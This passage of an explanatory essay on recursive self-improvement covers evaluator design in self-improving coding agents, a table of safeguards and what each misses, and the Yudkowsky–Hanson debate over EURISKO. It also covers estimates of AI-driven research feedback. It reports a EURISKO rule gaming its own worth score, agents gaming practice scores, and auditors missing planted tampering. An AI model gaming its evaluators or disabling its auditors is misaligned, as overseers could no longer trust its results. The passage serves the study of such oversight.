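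A fixed evaluator also limits which improvements a system can select for. If it counts only solved tasks, an edit that makes the agent's code easier for people to read does not raise the score. Once an agent solves nearly every task, the score can no longer show further improvements. Some work, such as writing a research paper, has no automatic test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that fixing the evaluator also kept Hyperagents from being fully self-modifying.

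### Letting evaluators change under supervision

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. The search runs in stages, and within each stage a single fixed evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators.

At the end of the stage, a rival evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator so that it doesn't compare agents by two different standards. The code that runs the search and calculates the scores stays fixed.

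The replacement rule limits how much accuracy an evaluator can lose in one replacement. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy on the examples, the new evaluator can be at most 2*η* less accurate than the old one. For example, if the measurements are off by up to 3 percentage points, a replacement can lower accuracy by at most 6 points. The rule doesn't limit losses in qualities that the examples don't capture.

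Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. It developed a code reviewer alongside the programming agent and used the reviewer's grades and ordinary tests to guide the search. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, while an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%.

In another experiment, agents wrote research papers and evolving reviewers judged them. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this bias, the new system collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer it selected accepted both kinds at similar rates and still judged 80% of the labelled papers correctly, although the more lenient reviewer was more accurate overall.

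The quality of the papers is harder to judge, because only language models reviewed them. The average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% with the fixed-evaluator search to 40.5% for the new system's best writer. But the four reviewers' individual acceptance rates for that writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer.

A similar test on mathematical proofs shows why the judges need to be independent. The new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, this advantage disappeared, and the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

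### What each safeguard catches

The table compares three common safeguards. Held-out tests are tasks that the system cannot see or use during its search.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protected code | Edits to the scores or scoring rules it covers | False inputs, and work that exploits gaps in the rules |
| Held-out tests | Gains that exist only on the practice tasks | Flaws that both sets of tasks share, and harm that neither measures |
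| Human review | Strange results and problems that nobody had planned a test for | Subtle changes, and most changes when there are too many to read |

Protecting only the formula for worth might not have stopped H59. Lenat could have exposed the rule with a kind of held-out test, by running EURISKO with and without it and counting the good conjectures. H59 would have made little or no difference to the count. He actually found the trick by watching a rule whose score seemed too good.

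Held-out tests are an independent check only while they stay separate from the search. Zhang and colleagues noted that hiding test tasks prevents the answers from leaking but doesn't stop agents from gaming the practice score. The held-out test may reveal this gaming only after the practice score has guided the whole run. If the designers then use the held-out results to choose which agents to develop further, the test tasks become part of the search.

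Lenat could check EURISKO's rules each morning, but larger searches make too many edits for a person to review. Reading each of FunSearch's two million programs for one minute would take a person almost 17 working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

Language models can read code much faster than people, but the best auditor that Wang and colleagues tested still missed 13.3% of the planted tampering. The system must also be unable to modify the auditor, because otherwise an edit could disable it, just as an edit could disable any of the safeguards that Lenat ruled out.

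## Do these systems show a limit to recursive self-improvement?

EURISKO wrote rules that improved its later edits, but these gains did not keep leading to more, and in 1984 Lenat turned to another project. This could mean that self-improvement always eventually stops, or only that EURISKO was too weak to sustain it. Which explanation is right depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

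### How one gain can lead to others

As an illustration, suppose that each improvement makes possible *k* further ones on average, all of the same size. One initial gain leads to *k* gains in the next round, *k*² in the round after that, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.8, the total is five, including the first gain. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no fixed bound.

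| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 14.2 | 221 | No fixed bound |

After ten rounds, the totals for 0.95 and 1.05 still differ by less than a factor of two, so early results may not show which kind of process is under way.

The value of *k* depends on the hit rate. If an improvement saves enough computing time for 1,000 extra edits, and one edit in 1,250 is an improvement, *k* is 0.8. If the easy improvements run out and the hit rate halves, *k* falls to 0.4 and the total drops from 5 to 1.7. If a better improver instead raises the hit rate to one in 800, *k* rises to 1.25.

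Both effects can occur in the same run, so a process can sustain itself for a while and then fade out. For example, if *k* starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round, the gains grow at first, then shrink, and the total is about 8.

A *k* below 1 doesn't limit what a system can achieve. It measures only the gains that earlier gains made possible, and a system can keep improving if somebody keeps trying more edits and some of them help.

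Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, develops a more detailed model for AI research. The counterpart of *k* is

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the share of that effect that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. For example, if *a* is 3, σ is 2 and χ is 0.5, *R* is 0.75. If faster review raised χ to 0.8, *R* would rise to 1.2.

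In Burtsev's basic model, adding computers or researchers speeds up progress but leaves *R* unchanged, so rapid progress doesn't show that *R* is above 1. The time it takes to build each new system also matters, because with *R* at 1.2, the knock-on gains grow by at most 20% per development cycle, however much research a laboratory does in between.

Laboratories that learn from one another can together exceed 1 even if none does alone. If each of two laboratories gets 0.7 from its own gains and 0.4 from the other's, the combined value is 1.1.

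### Why did EURISKO stop?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about EURISKO in blog posts in late 2008. The posts later appeared in a book.

Yudkowsky used *k* in much the same way as above. His example of a low value was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for further speedups. If the extra gains are proportional, *k* is 0.2, and the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

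EURISKO could also edit the rules that edited its rules, so Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. But he thought its *k* was too low: "Its self-improvements did not spark a sufficient number of new self-improvements." Its edits were either blind or followed simple rules, and it lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

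If Yudkowsky was right, EURISKO's failure does not show a limit for stronger systems. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" (grow explosively) when applied to itself, and he expected outcomes in between to be rare.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored the lesson Lenat himself drew, which Hanson put as "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little." Hanson found this plausible and pointed out that it made a sudden explosion through better program design less likely. If a program is held back by a lack of knowledge, it can't quickly gain that knowledge by editing its own rules.

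Lenat acted on this view. EURISKO needed people to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject, and according to LessWrong, this led him to start Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had taken 100 person-years of work, and that its staff had written about a million facts and rules by hand, covering roughly 100,000 concepts. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about five facts or rules per person per hour. In a later talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat described computers as "fine idiot savants" that lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge people share.

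People were already disagreeing over this lesson in 1998. In a mailing-list discussion that year, *Re: Singularity*, one participant argued that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

Schmidhuber offered another explanation in 1987. According to Ren and colleagues, he argued that EURISKO depended on its user because it could not adequately assign credit itself. If he was right, EURISKO could not have sustained even the progress Lenat reported without its user.

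Nobody measured *k* for EURISKO, so these explanations remain hard to separate. Lenat counted the valuable heuristics EURISKO found in mathematics, but not how many of them helped to find others.

### What later systems add

Results with language models support Lenat's claim that knowledge matters. When random edits replaced the language model in FunSearch, the system could no longer find the largest sets. The model's knowledge of code and mathematics accounted for some of what Yudkowsky attributed to insight, so Lenat's and Yudkowsky's explanations are closer than they first appeared.

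But language models learned this knowledge from ordinary text rather than from hand-written facts, as Lenat had planned. Hanson had expected programs to be able to use Cyc's organised knowledge well before they could use ordinary human writing. The design of the learning system therefore mattered a great deal, because it determined which knowledge a machine could absorb.

The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that knowledge and self-editing work best together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original agent code, but it did better with the evolved code. This counts against a strict claim that knowledge matters more than self-editing, although the two models may not have differed much in knowledge.

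The evolved code also transferred to another benchmark, and the Hyperagents improver transferred from paper review and robotics to grading mathematics. EURISKO's general heuristics likewise remained useful after the Traveller rules changed. But modern agents need much less hand-entered knowledge for a new subject, because the language model already contains some knowledge of most subjects.

There is also some evidence that self-improving systems get better at making improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, new agents more often kept the ability to edit code when the agents that produced them had already been improved.

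In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) tested a much simpler case. A program had to learn an unknown yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher about chosen inputs, and in one version it could revise the procedure that chose the questions. Partway through, the most common inputs changed. The table shows the average share of inputs whose answers the program could already determine with certainty after that change, while it was still learning.

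| Procedure for choosing questions | Share of answers already certain |
|---|---|
| Frozen before the change | 9.4% |
| Restarted from the beginning | 45.5% |
| Inherited and revised | 49.7% |

Revising the inherited procedure worked clearly better than leaving it unchanged, but only slightly better than starting from scratch. A simple fixed rule that picked the most informative question from the current sample did better than all three and needed less computation. Inherited improvements can therefore help, but less than a good human design.

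Lu also proved that no general method can always work out, from the code of arbitrary programs, which finite set of questions would guarantee a correct answer everywhere. This limits what a system can certify about what it has learned. According to Lu, it does not limit practical improvement, because a system can get better without such a guarantee.

Hyperagents comes closest to testing whether gains compound. If a better improver kept producing still better improvers, a system that inherited one should pull further ahead over time. But in the mathematics-grading test, the inherited improver helped mainly at the beginning, and the final difference could have been due to chance.

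A *k* below 1 would make gains level off, but so could the maximum score or the frozen language model, whatever the value of *k*.

### Models that do AI research

AI companies also use models to help develop their successors. Each successor has new weights, so this process avoids the limit set by a frozen model. People still set goals, supervise the work and decide what to train, and each cycle includes building a new model, so this is different from a program editing itself. But a better model can speed up work on the next one.

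In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

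*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and separate Claude models rated how automated they were, so Anthropic was assessing its own work with its own product.

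The index also doesn't measure speed. A modest gain in reliability could move many tasks from helping to leading at once without making research much faster. Other steps can also limit the speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes 10% of the time and everything else becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 5.3 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the process would be only ten times as fast.

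Choosing what to work on may be another bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. AM and EURISKO faced a similar problem, because nobody had a reliable score for how interesting a concept was.

Evidence from outside the laboratories is thinner and less favourable. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research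 before automating all of it.

METR also tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reported that each further 1% speedup took people roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, although METR considered this figure very uncertain. Most of the time went into ideas that didn't work. METR gave the models up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four such speedups, but the models made only small contributions.

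The models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so further improvements were rare. The test therefore shows how they perform late in a search, not how much they could improve an unoptimised program.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They calculated a product of three quantities, which plays a similar role to *k* and must exceed 1 for this to happen.

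The first quantity is the return on research, which is how fast algorithms become more efficient compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much AI capability increases when algorithms become more efficient. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and set this third quantity at 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index.

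With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided none of that gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

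The product is then about 0.56. In the simple model above, this value of *k* would turn one gain into about 2.3. Feedback this strong would add to progress from other sources but could not keep progress accelerating by itself. It would also fall in the middle ground that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, although AI research still depends on people and computing power from outside the loop.

The estimate is sensitive to several inputs:

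| Assumption changed | Estimated gain per point | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Staff are only twice as productive | 4% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year | 9% | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, though such surveys have their own problems. But the feedback seems to be getting stronger, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The tenfold figure for algorithms comes from another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With that figure, the feedback would already be strong enough, unless research effort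 had also grown faster than they assumed.

In a July research note published by METR (2026), two of the authors had called the calibration "very loose". They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also avoided the term "recursive self-improvement", because some people use it for any process in which a model's abilities help improve it, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. The Darwin Gödel Machine could meet the first definition while falling far short of the others.

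Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part's cost by 90% lowers the total by 45%, but even making it free would lower the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues describe this pattern as a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration could plausibly be confined at first to work that is easy to check, such as making code faster.

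The most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable model increases research effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it with controlled trials that compare researchers' progress with different models, and ask laboratories to publish how much they spend on people, experiments and running models for research. Outsiders may get better access to such information. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to internal data and systems comparable to what its own employees have.
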